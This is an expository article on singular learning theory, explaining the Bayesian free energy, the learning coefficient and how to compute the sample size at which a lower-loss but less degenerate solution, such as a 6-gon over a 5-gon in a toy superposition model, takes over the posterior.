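# When a general solution overtakes specialised ones in Bayesian learning: fit, degeneracy and sample size

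## Fit, degeneracy and the Bayesian free energy

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe began developing it around 1999. Its central result is a formula for the probability that a model, or one kind of solution inside a model, gives to a sample of n examples. This probability depends on how well the solution fits the data and how far the parameters can move around it without spoiling the fit. The balance between these two properties shifts as n grows, so a solution that has most of the probability at a thousand examples may have almost none at a million.

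### Posterior, loss and free energy

A network with d weights, written together as w, assigns a probability to every possible output for each input. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over all settings of the weights. It multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the observed examples, then rescales the product so that the total is one, which gives the posterior. Ordinary training by gradient descent instead returns a single w, and how closely its choices track the posterior is an open question.

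The loss of a setting w, measured in nats, is the average over examples of −ln p, where p is the probability w gives to the right answer. A network that gives probability 0.5 to every right answer has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The average over the sample is the training loss, Lₙ(w), and its expected value is the population loss, L(w). Probabilities of independent examples multiply, so w gives the whole sample probability exp(−nLₙ(w)), and the posterior density is proportional to exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w). Because n multiplies the loss in the exponent, even a small difference in loss has a large effect when the sample is large. If one setting's training loss is 0.01 nats lower than another's, the probability it gives the sample is 2.7 times as high at 100 examples and about 22,000 times as high at 1,000.

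That comparison is between single points, though, and a single point has no probability of its own. Probability belongs to regions, and a region with slightly worse loss can be vastly larger. If it is twice as wide in each of 100 directions, it has about 10³⁰ times the volume. The free energy takes account of both effects:

F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral is the probability of the sample averaged over the prior on the weights, so a low free energy means a high probability. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, also notes that the expected free energy rises with each new example by exactly the expected loss of the posterior's prediction for that example. F is therefore the total log loss, in nats, from predicting the sample one example at a time and updating the posterior after each one.

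### The learning coefficient

Let w₀ be a local minimum of the population loss, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss of nearby weights. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near w₀ with K(w) < ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to show that, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The whole number m is the multiplicity, usually 1 in simple cases, and c is a constant. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens. The solution is then highly degenerate, meaning that many changes to the weights barely change the loss.

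Three small losses show how the exponent behaves. Let each weight range over the interval from −1 to 1.

- For K = w², the excess loss is below ε when w lies within √ε of zero. That is an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For K = w⁴, the condition is that w lies within ε^(1/4) of zero. The length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- For K = w₁² with two weights, w₁ must lie within √ε of zero and w₂ can be anything. The region is a strip of area 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

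At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, these regions fill 1%, 10% and 1% of the available space. For an ordinary two-dimensional bowl, K = w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, which fills less than 0.01% of the square, and λ = 1. The classical count of one half per parameter gives the correct λ for the bowl but is too high for the strip, where the second weight has no effect on the loss and adds nothing to λ.

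The multiplicity m can exceed 1 when directions of degeneracy cross. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works out the case K = a²b². The loss is zero along both axes, and the region where K < ε is a cross-shaped neighbourhood with an area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Such products occur throughout neural networks because a weight in one layer multiplies the output of the layer before, so if the later weight is zero, the earlier one can change freely.

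For harder losses, λ and m can be found by changing coordinates. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees a change of coordinates, w = g(u), that turns K locally into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change scales volume by a factor proportional to u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) and so on. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The loss w⁴ already has this form, with k = 2 and h = 0, so λ is again 1/4. In a²b² both ratios are 1/2, so the multiplicity m is 2. Finding g is hard, and nobody has done it for most networks, so researchers estimate λ by sampling.

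Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time the tolerance halves. They prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables does not change λ. The constant c can change, which is one reason to treat the exponent λ as the real measure of degeneracy and c as a detail, although c can matter at small n.

### Watanabe's formula

Watanabe's theorem connects this geometry to the free energy. With w₀ now the best weights in the model,

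F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term

The first term, the fit, is the loss of the best weights multiplied by the number of examples. The second is the penalty for having to find those weights. It grows slowly, since log n only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, as n goes from a thousand to a million. The third term is zero when m = 1 and small otherwise (log log n is 2.6 when n is a million). The last, called the constant term below, includes the effects of c and the prior. It varies from sample to sample but does not grow with n.

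The logarithm follows from the volume law. If we factor exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) out of the integral and ignore sampling noise, we are left with the integral of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. This exponential is close to one where K is well below 1/n and close to zero where K is well above 1/n, so the integral is roughly the volume of the region where K < 1/n. The volume law at ε = 1/n gives c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) for this volume, and its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n − log c.

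The small examples confirm this. With a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, the penalty is ½ log n + 0.12 for K = w² and ¼ log n + 0.10 for K = w⁴. At n = 10,000, these are 4.7 and 2.4 nats. The difference of 2.3 nats makes the flatter solution about ten times as probable as the other at identical loss.

The sketch leaves out sampling noise, which took most of the mathematical work to handle. Near a singular solution, the noise in Lₙ relative to the excess loss has a well-defined limit in Hironaka's coordinates but not in the original weights. Watanabe shows that, in those coordinates, the noise contributes only to the bounded term. The theorem also implies an expected excess loss of about λ/n on the next example, because F is a sum of prediction losses and its penalty is λ log n. For λ = 10 and n = 1,000, that is 0.01 nats.

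*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) sets out the theorem's conditions: the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the weights range over a closed and bounded set with the best ones in its interior, and the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can break the last condition. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) finds solutions of a small ReLU network at which the population loss is not analytic. A prior that is positive at the solution affects only the constant term. However, Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at singularities, which makes λ at least d/2 there and removes the advantage of degeneracy.

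Relatively finite variance is the condition that matters most in practice. It concerns the difference between the log-probabilities that w₀ and w give to each example, for weights w near the best ones. The mean of this difference is the excess loss K(w), and the condition requires the mean of its square to be at most a fixed multiple of K(w). This holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Otherwise it can fail, and Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. They add that the technical conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that one can often relax them case by case.

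### The regular case and BIC

A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the loss around the best weights curves upwards in every direction. The region where K < ε is then an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in each of d directions. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1, and Watanabe's formula becomes

F ≈ nLₙ + (d/2) log n

This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and statisticians still use to choose between models. Each parameter adds a penalty of half of log n, regardless of what it does in the model.

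In a singular model with a positive prior, d/2 is only an upper limit on λ. Watanabe gives the example of a small neural network with three weights, a, b and c, whose excess loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. BIC would use a coefficient of 3/2, but resolving the singularity gives λ = 3/4. With a thousand examples, the penalty λ log n is 5.2 nats instead of 10.4. Large networks have far more redundancy than this one, so their parameter count is a poor guide to their free energy.

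### A free energy for each solution

So far λ has described a whole model. But the integral that defines F is a sum over weights, and nothing prevents splitting it. Divide the space of weights into regions, each around one solution, where a solution is a local minimum or other critical point of the loss together with its surroundings (physicists, and many papers in this field, say "phase"). Write F(A) for minus the logarithm of the integral over region A alone. The posterior probability of A is then exp(−F(A)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all regions, and the odds between two regions are

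P(A) / P(B) = exp(F(B) − F(A))

A free energy difference of one nat gives odds of 2.7 to 1, five nats about 150 to 1, and ten nats 22,000 to 1. The region with the lowest free energy therefore has nearly all of the posterior probability unless another region is within a few nats of it or there are very many other regions. For the same reason, the free energy of the whole model is close to that of its best region, with an error of at most the logarithm of the number of regions.

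Watanabe's formula applies to each region separately, with that region's own loss, learning coefficient and multiplicity. Lau and colleagues call the coefficient of a single solution its local learning coefficient (LLC). Their derivation assumes relatively finite variance within the region and that no equally good point nearby is more degenerate than w₀. Chen and colleagues fold the slow log log n term into the constant and work with

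F(A) ≈ nL(A) + λ(A) log n + c(A)

Suppose solution B has a lower loss than solution A but a larger λ. While n is small, the difference in λ log n can outweigh the difference in the loss term, so that A holds more of the posterior. The loss term grows in proportion to n, faster than λ log n, so B eventually overtakes A. The n at which their free energies are equal is the critical sample size, and the shift of posterior mass from A to B around that point is a Bayesian phase transition.

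If the two losses are exactly equal and both solutions give the same predictions on the data distribution, λ determines which one has the larger posterior share. Levine describes this case, in which the share of the most degenerate neighbourhoods keeps growing with n. If the losses are equal but the predictions differ, the solution with the smaller λ does not reliably have the larger share. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, fit a single S-shaped curve to a function that rises, stays level and falls again. The curve can follow the rise or the fall, and the two fits are equally good on average. On any particular sample, one fits better by chance, and its lead, summed over the examples, is of order √n. Once n is large, this lead exceeds any multiple of log n and so outweighs the difference in degeneracy.

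A more general worry is that the theorem describes the limit of large n, while a phase transition happens at a particular, finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and address it with an experiment, since theory alone may not show whether the formula is accurate in a given range. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same limitation as the reason for developing a version of the theory that holds at finite n.

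Watanabe's papers of 1999 and 2001 derived the expected free energy for models that can reproduce the true distribution. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, described how the free energy behaves from sample to sample, and a 2010 paper extended the theory beyond models that can reproduce the true distribution. Section 7.6 of the book contains the idea of comparing regions, which the papers by Chen, Lau and their colleagues build on. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2013, estimates the free energy by sampling, without knowledge of the true distribution. Current estimates of the LLC are a local version of WBIC.

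### A lookup table and an addition algorithm

Suppose a network has to add two numbers between 0 and 99 and give the last two digits. There are 10,000 possible questions. One solution is a lookup table, in which some weights store the answer to 37 + 85, others the answer to 12 + 9, and so on. These are specialised mechanisms, which each handle a limited set of cases. Another solution is an addition algorithm. This is a general mechanism, a single computation that handles every pair, including pairs absent from training. Small transformers can learn such algorithms. Levine cites networks trained on this wrap-around addition that use a "clock" method based on Fourier analysis.

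The table can start with a few hundred stored answers. Its loss is then high, because most questions have no entry, and its learning coefficient λ is presumably low, because most of the weights remain free. Every further entry lowers the loss and constrains more weights. If the entries use separate weights and contribute separately to the loss, their learning coefficients add, which Watanabe lists among the basic properties of λ. The algorithm is useless until it is more or less complete, but its λ need not grow with the number of questions it answers.

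The theory does not guarantee that the algorithm has the smaller λ, even though anyone can describe addition in a sentence and a table takes pages. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1 and the output w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the excess loss grows as the square of the distance, so the identity function has λ = 1/2. Near w = 0 it grows as w¹⁶, so the random table has λ = 1/16. Leaving constants aside, at a thousand examples the λ log n term of the free energy is 3 nats lower for the table. Lau and colleagues call their example contrived, and suspect that the weights of a real network are more like source code than like a parameter that blends two ready-made functions. Still, λ measures how much of a particular network's weight space implements a solution, which cannot be inferred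 just from a short description in English or in code.

So the comparison has to be made numerically for a given network and task, to find the sample size above which the addition algorithm has more posterior probability than the table. A separate question is whether a network trained by gradient descent switches from the table to the algorithm at a similar sample size.

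## Calculating the sample size at which a costlier solution takes over

Let A be the solution that holds most of the posterior at small sample sizes, and let B be a rival with a lower loss. In the addition example, A is a partly filled lookup table and B is the algorithm. Subtracting A's approximate free energy, nL + λ log n + c, from B's gives

F(B) − F(A) = nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc

Here ΔL is B's loss minus A's, and Δλ and Δc are the same differences for the learning coefficient and the constant term. A leads while the right-hand side is positive, and the critical sample size is the n that solves

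nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

Suppose that the algorithm's loss is 0.05 nats lower than the table's, that its λ is 40 higher, and that the constant terms are equal. At 1,000 examples, the algorithm gains 50 nats from its better fit but loses 276 from its larger λ, so the table has practically all of the posterior. At 10,000 examples, the algorithm gains 500 nats and loses 368. The gain and the loss are equal at about 7,100 examples.

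### When a crossing exists

ΔL is negative by assumption, so the loss term favours B at every n. If B also has a smaller λ and a smaller constant term, all three terms favour it. Then A never leads, and there is no transition, as Chen and colleagues point out.

B usually has a larger λ than A. In that case, F(B) − F(A) rises at first, because log n grows quickly while n is small. It peaks at n = Δλ/|ΔL| and then falls, so B can overtake A only once. In the addition example, the peak is at 800 examples, and B overtakes A at about nine times that number.

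With equal constant terms, the equation becomes

n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL

For n above 1, the left side has a minimum of e ≈ 2.72, at n = e. If the right side is below e, the equation has no root and B leads at every sample size. For example, if B's λ is 1 higher and its loss is 0.5 nats lower, the right side is 2. If the right side is above e, the equation has two roots. The larger one is the critical sample size, and the smaller one lies between 1 and e, where a formula for large n doesn't apply.

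Unequal constant terms change the condition. At the peak, A's lead is Δλ(log(Δλ/|ΔL|) − 1) + Δc, and a crossing exists only if this is positive. A large Δc in A's favour can also create a crossing that the other two terms would not produce. If B has the lower loss and a λ no larger than A's, the difference falls steadily as n grows, so A leads at the start only if Δc is greater than |ΔL|. With equal λ the crossing is simply at n = Δc/|ΔL|. (Equal losses remove the term in n altogether and need separate treatment.)

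No elementary formula gives n, but iteration finds it quickly. Rewrite the equation as

n = (Δλ log n + Δc) / |ΔL|

then put a guess for n into the right side, and use the result as the next guess. Because log n changes slowly, a bad guess does little harm. Near the solution, each step multiplies the error by about Δλ/(n|ΔL|), which is less than one anywhere beyond the peak. Software with the Lambert W function can solve the equation in one step: n = −R W₋₁(−exp(−Δc/Δλ)/R), with R = Δλ/|ΔL|.

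### Polygons in a small autoencoder

The exact value of λ is unknown for most networks. Chen and colleagues chose a network for which they could derive it, the toy model of superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced this model in 2022 to study how a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it into a smaller number of hidden units.

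The version that matters here has six inputs and two hidden units. In each example exactly one of the six inputs, or features, is active. Its strength is a random number between 0 and 1, and the other five inputs are zero. The network assigns each feature an arrow in the plane and a bias, which makes 12 + 6 = 18 weights. When feature i is active with strength μ, the output for feature j is

ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)

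where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the two arrows and bⱼ is the bias. If the arrows are at least a right angle apart, their product is zero or negative, and with a bias of zero or below the ReLU outputs zero, as it should. Arrows closer together interfere, so that feature j appears in the output when only i was in the input. A negative bias suppresses the interference, at the cost of also wiping out weak signals.

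Only four arrows fit in the plane at right angles, so with six features, some arrows must interfere or some features must go without an arrow. Chen and colleagues prove that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth feature. In the 6-gon, all six features have an arrow, but neighbouring arrows are only 60 degrees apart and interfere more.

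Around both polygons the loss is flat in some directions and curves upwards quadratically in the rest, so the learning coefficient λ is half the number of curved directions. Rotating a whole polygon never changes the loss. For the 6-gon this is the only flat direction, which leaves 17 curved ones and λ = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow's two weights and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, as long as the arrow stays short and the bias negative. These three extra flat directions leave 14 curved ones and λ = 7.

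The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and the 6-gon 0.04819. The published arrow lengths and biases show where the difference of 0.02055 arises. The 6-gon's loss is about 0.032 higher on average on the five features that both polygons represent, but about 0.285 lower on the feature that the 5-gon does not represent. That feature is active in one example out of six, which is often enough to make the 6-gon's overall loss lower.

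Chen and colleagues count only the prior in the constant term. This prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every weight, so its negative log density is half the sum of the squared weights, plus a number that is the same for both polygons. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so its half-sum is 6.378, compared with 3.624 for the 5-gon. The difference is Δc = 2.7535.

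With ΔL = −0.02055, Δλ = 1.5 and this Δc, a first guess of 1,000 gives 638, then 605, 602 and 601, where the iteration converges. The table shows how the terms add up at other sample sizes.

| Sample size | Loss term | λ term | Constant term | F(6-gon) − F(5-gon) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.1 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 730:1 for the 5-gon |
| 400 | −8.2 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 34:1 for the 5-gon |
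| 500 | −10.3 | 9.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 6:1 for the 5-gon |
| 600 | −12.3 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 | even |
| 700 | −14.4 | 9.8 | 2.8 | −1.8 | 6:1 for the 6-gon |
| 1,000 | −20.6 | 10.4 | 2.8 | −7.4 | 1,700:1 for the 6-gon |

### How much depends on the constant term

Dropping the free energy's constant term, which does not grow with n, lowers the predicted crossing from 601 to about 445, a reduction of about a quarter. Under the same approximation, the crossing would be at about 485 if the prior had a standard deviation of 2, and at about 1,040 if it had a standard deviation of 0.5. If the prior favoured the 6-gon by more than 4.9 nats, the equation would have no solution and the 5-gon would never lead.

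Chen and colleagues explain that the constant matters less as the sample grows, because dividing the crossing equation by log n leaves Δλ unchanged and turns Δc into Δc/log n. In this network Δλ and Δc are both of order 1 and log n is between 5 and 7, so they expect the constant to shift the answer without dominating it. For the move from a square with one positive bias to the 5-gon, they calculate 380 examples with the constant and 327 without it.

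An error in λ is more serious. One extra nat in Δc moves the 5-gon's crossing with the 6-gon by about 55 examples, while one extra unit in Δλ moves it by about 350. For the square with one positive bias, the figure of 380 assumes Δλ = 2. Chen and colleagues also estimated the square's λ by sampling and got 5.76, with a standard deviation of 1.5. That estimate makes Δλ about 1.24 and lowers the crossing to roughly 240.

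The prior density is also only one part of the true constant term. The approximation leaves out how sharply the loss curves around each polygon, which matters because a narrow valley has less volume than a wide one with the same λ. It also treats the 5-gon's unused bias as close to zero. That bias can be any negative number, so Chen and colleagues list 3.624 as a lower bound.

### The sampling test

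To see whether the shift happens, Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at a range of sample sizes. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), an algorithm that moves through the space of weights and visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, and on each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points. Each chain ran for 5,000 steps after a warm-up of 500, and they kept every tenth step, giving 3,000 settings of the weights per dataset.

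They then sorted the sampled weights into regions. They identified the polygon by counting the corners of the arrows' convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains them all) and the variant by counting the positive biases. This rule can misclassify samples, so they also projected the samples onto a two-dimensional map and inspected members of each cluster by eye. At 500, 700 and 1,000 examples, the clusters consisted of the expected polygons.

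The 6-gon replaced the 5-gon as the most common solution between 600 and 700 examples, close to the calculated 601. Below 400 examples the comparison stops being useful because the posterior spreads out, many samples lie far from any known solution, and high-loss variants of the square begin to appear. With very large samples, the posterior becomes so concentrated that the chains cannot move between regions. At 4,000 examples most chains started in a variant of the 5-gon and rarely left it, so the measured share of the 6-gon depended mostly on where the chains had started. The comparison is therefore usable from about 400 examples to somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000, and the only clear crossing in that range is between the 5-gon and the 6-gon.

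The same experiment with fewer inputs also fit the theory. With five inputs, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as n grew. With four inputs, the 4-gon reproduces every input perfectly, and it dominated throughout. Chen and colleagues argue that zero loss makes this inevitable at every n, but the crossing equation does not imply that. A 4-gon with one arrow switched off has a loss of 1/12 and a λ 1 lower than the full 4-gon's. If their prior term is used for the constant, this partial 4-gon should dominate below about 54 examples, although the formula may not be accurate at such small n.

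### A factor of one half

The agreement between 601 and the observed range is less secure than it looks. Chen and colleagues define the probability of an output as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), where x is the input and f(x) is the network's reconstruction of it, so the loss in nats is half the squared error plus a constant. The calculation that gives 601 uses their L, which is the whole squared error. Halving ΔL and changing nothing else moves the crossing to about 1,317.

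The right number to compare with the experiment depends on the likelihood the sampler used. The appendix on the sampling experiments refers to the likelihood with the ½. *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a post that presents the same results, defines the loss as the whole squared error and the posterior as exp(−nLₙ) times the prior, without the ½. If the post describes the sampler correctly, theory and experiment agree. If the appendix does, the formula gives odds of 17:1 in favour of the 5-gon at 1,000 examples, where the sampled posterior consisted mainly of 6-gons. To put the crossing at 650 examples, Δc would have to be about −3.0 instead of 2.75. The two descriptions contradict each other, and neither contains evidence to show which is correct.

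The experiment shows that the posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as n grows, somewhere in the hundreds of examples. It does not yet show that the formula can locate such a shift to within ten per cent. *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition* itself warns against taking the precision of 601 too literally, because the figure rests on an asymptotic approximation.

The factor of ½ also shows a weakness in the constant term. Halving the loss has the same effect on the posterior, on average, as halving the number of examples, so if an exact calculation gave 601 examples without the ½, it would give 1,202 with it. The formula gives 1,317 because its constant term stays the same when the loss is rescaled, whereas the true Δc would fall by Δλ log 2, or about 1.04 nats.

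### The shift is gradual and varies between datasets

The shift from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is gradual, unlike an abrupt phase transition in physics such as the freezing of water. Near the critical sample size of 601 examples, F(6-gon) − F(5-gon) falls by 0.02055 − 1.5/601 = 0.018 nats with each new example. Odds of 10:1 correspond to 2.3 nats, so going from 10:1 for the 5-gon to 10:1 for the 6-gon takes a change of 4.6 nats, or about 255 examples. The transition runs from about 470 to 727 examples, a range almost half the critical sample size.

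Larger differences in λ make the shift sharper relative to the sample size at which it occurs. If ΔL is again −0.02 but Δλ is 1,000, which could easily happen in a large network, the crossing is at about 671,000 examples. The change from 10:1 one way to 10:1 the other still takes only about 250 examples, so it would look like a vertical line on a plot of posterior share against n.

These figures use population losses, but the posterior depends on the training loss, which varies between datasets. The size of this effect can be calculated because the published weights determine each polygon's loss on every possible input. For a 5-gon that ignores one particular feature, the difference between its loss and the 6-gon's has a standard deviation of about 0.17 per example. Nearly all of this variation comes from how often and how strongly the ignored feature is active. Summed over 600 examples,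 the standard deviation is 0.17 × √600, or about 4.2 nats. A shift of one standard deviation would turn even odds into 67:1 in either direction, or move the crossing by about 230 examples. The published curves are averages over ten datasets, so they also obscure the differences between individual datasets.

The 5-gon also has a systematic advantage, because it can ignore any one of the six features with the same population loss. In a given dataset, one feature will by chance have been active less often or less strongly than the others, and the posterior concentrates on the 5-gon that ignores it. The 6-gon gets no such benefit, because every arrangement of its arrows has the same loss on every input. Nagayasu and Watanabe describe this effect for equally good solutions with different predictions, and here it occurs within a single region. It also means that the region does not satisfy the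 condition of relatively finite variance, which Chen and colleagues assume for each region.

At 600 examples, the best of the six versions fits the data on average about 5.5 nats better than its population loss implies. This benefit grows as √n, and including it in the crossing equation raises the predicted crossing from 601 examples to about 980. In the experiment, the shift came at 600 to 700, so some other error must roughly cancel this one. The omitted curvature is a plausible candidate because it enters the constant term. The formula has two known gaps and the experimental result is an average over ten noisy datasets, so their close match is weaker evidence than it appears.

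In large networks, chance differences of this kind could matter much more than the width of the transition. If the standard deviation in the case with Δλ = 1,000 were also 0.17 per example, the crossing would vary by about 7,500 examples between datasets. That is thirty times the width of the transition in any one dataset, but only about one per cent of the critical sample size.

### Solutions that never lead

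With more than two solutions, comparing them in pairs can mislead. Chen and colleagues distinguish local transitions, in which two solutions swap places anywhere in the ranking by posterior mass, from global ones, in which the top solution changes. A local transition can involve two solutions that together hold almost none of the posterior.

The 5⁺-gon is a solution of this kind. It is a 5-gon whose sixth bias is exactly 1/12. It always outputs 1/12 instead of zero for the feature it does not represent, which is a slightly better guess and lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180. But the bias must now have that exact value and the sixth arrow must have length zero, so three flat directions disappear and λ rises from 7 to 8.5.

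The 5⁺-gon has a lower loss and a higher λ than the 5-gon, and the crossing equation gives a critical sample size of about 1,594. However, the 6-gon has the same λ as the 5⁺-gon, 8.5, and a lower loss, 0.04819. If the constant terms are equal, the 6-gon's free energy is lower than the 5⁺-gon's at every sample size, by 0.0136 nats per example. When the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon, the 6-gon's free energy is already about 20 nats lower than that of either.

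The general rule can be shown on a plot with each solution as a point, λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis. A string pulled tight under the points, from the one with the smallest λ to the one with the lowest loss, traces their lower convex boundary. If the constant terms are equal, a solution above this boundary never has the lowest free energy.

To see why, write the free energy as n(L + λ(log n)/n). At a given n, (log n)/n is the amount by which the loss must fall to offset one more unit of λ. All points with the same free energy lie on a straight line with slope −(log n)/n. The best solution is the first point that such a line meets as we slide it up from below, and that point is always on the string. As n grows, (log n)/n falls, from 0.046 nats per unit of λ at 100 examples to 0.0069 at 1,000. The line becomes flatter, and its point of contact moves along the string towards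 higher λ and lower loss.

Averaging leads to the same conclusion. Suppose C lies above the straight line between A and B, at a fraction t of the way from A to B. Its λ is the weighted average (1 − t)λ(A) + tλ(B), but its loss is higher than the same weighted average of their losses. C's free energy is therefore higher than the weighted average of A's and B's, and so higher than at least one of them.

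Compared with the 5-gon, the 6-gon lowers the loss by 0.0137 for each unit of λ it adds, and the 5⁺-gon lowers it by only 0.0046. The 6-gon therefore overtakes the 5-gon at a smaller sample size than the 5⁺-gon would, and after that the 5⁺-gon has no advantage over the 6-gon. Between 500 and 1,000 examples, the sampled posterior contained some 5⁺-gons, but always far fewer than the leading polygon.

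A second case has five inputs. The 4-gon has a loss of 0.06667, a variant with one positive bias 0.05667, and the 5-gon 0.01583. The variant's λ is 1 higher than the 4-gon's, so moving to it lowers the loss by 0.010 per unit of λ. The loss is not analytic at the 4-gon, where λ ranges from 4 to 5.5 depending on the direction of approach. The 5-gon has λ = 7, so moving to it from the 4-gon lowers the loss by between 0.017 and 0.034 per unit of λ. The variant therefore lies above the boundary whichever value is right. In theory it should never dominate, and in the samples it never did. The crossing between the 4-gon and the 5-gon is less certain, falling anywhere from about 190 to 380 examples depending on the 4-gon's λ.

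Chen and colleagues derive a related rule for successive transitions. If the posterior moves from A to B at one sample size and from B to C at a larger one, and the constant terms are equal, then the loss must fall by less per unit of λ from B to C than from A to B. A measured sequence of solutions that breaks this rule cannot be a sequence of such transitions unless the constant terms differ.

Unequal constant terms allow exceptions, but only at small n. A solution at height h above the boundary can lead only if its constant term is more than nh below the weighted average of its neighbours' constant terms. The 5⁺-gon's smaller weights make its constant term about 2.75 nats lower than the 6-gon's. This puts it ahead of the 6-gon below 202 examples, but the 5-gon is ahead of both at those sample sizes.

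### Transitions at a fixed sample size

With n held fixed, the crossing equation gives the difference in loss at which two solutions tie. Changing the data distribution until the difference reaches that value can then produce a transition. Liam Carroll's 2021 master's thesis, which he summarises in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, demonstrates such transitions in the Bayesian posterior of simple ReLU networks, two years before the work on polygons. The fourth post in his series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023) presents the experiments again.

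One of them uses a network with two hidden units, trained on data from another network of the same form. An angle θ controls how far apart the weight vectors of the two true units point. The vectors move closer together as θ increases, and at π/2 (about 1.57) they line up, so a single unit can replace both. Sampling from the posterior showed that the learner switched from two units to one at θ ≈ 1.26, well below the value at which one unit could reproduce the data exactly.

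The one-unit solution has five effective parameters and the two-unit solution has nine. Half of each count is used in place of λ, which is not strictly defined for these ReLU networks. These halves differ by 2, so with equal constant terms the posterior favours the one-unit solution as long as its excess loss is below 2 log n/n. For 1,000 examples, that threshold would be 0.014 nats. The prior probably helped the one-unit solution too, because it was centred on zero and so favoured a unit with no weight.

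In another experiment, two arrangements of the hidden units computed the same function at one end of the range of true distributions. The posterior always favoured one over the other. The less favoured arrangement stopped being a solution partway through the range, when the true distribution had moved too far from anything it could represent. Carroll speculates that the two arrangements may have had the same learning coefficient λ and differed only in the finer geometry summarised by the constant term. If so, he could not have predicted from the loss and λ alone which arrangement the posterior would favour.

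## Measuring the learning coefficient when no formula is known

Solving the crossing equation requires the learning coefficient λ of both solutions. Chen and colleagues derived λ for their polygons, in a network of 18 weights. For other networks, the most reliable method is to count the directions in weight space that change the loss, but this works only where the minima form a smooth surface. Deep linear networks have an exact formula. For almost all other networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones.

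### Counting directions

As with the polygons, λ is half the number of directions that leave the surface of minima, provided that the surface is smooth and the loss curves upwards quadratically in each of them. When it is unclear whether these conditions hold, counting still gives bounds. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has one nonzero eigenvalue for each direction of quadratic curvature. Half the number of nonzero eigenvalues is a lower bound on λ, since directions in which the loss grows more slowly can only add to it. An upper bound is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the set of minima. If the two bounds agree, they give λ exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note in *From Global to Local* that deep linear networks always attain the upper bound but that other models can fall below it. For example, the loss w⁴ has bounds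 of 0 and 1/2, but its true λ is 1/4. In a trained network, however, many eigenvalues are tiny without being zero, so the number counted as nonzero depends on where one sets the threshold.

### Exact values for linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinearity between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, and this redundancy makes the minima degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for λ that covers any number of layers and any widths. A network with two matrices is reduced-rank regression, a statistical model that predicts several outputs through a usually narrow middle layer.

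For two d × d matrices whose product must equal a matrix of rank r, the formula reduces to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + 3(d − r)²/8

with an extra 1/8 if d − r is odd. With d = 10 and r = 4, λ is 45.5. A single 10 × 10 matrix has λ = 50, three matrices have 44 and four have 43.5, even though the number of weights rises from 100 to 400. Lau and colleagues found the same decline with depth when they applied the formula to randomly generated networks with up to 800 hidden layers.

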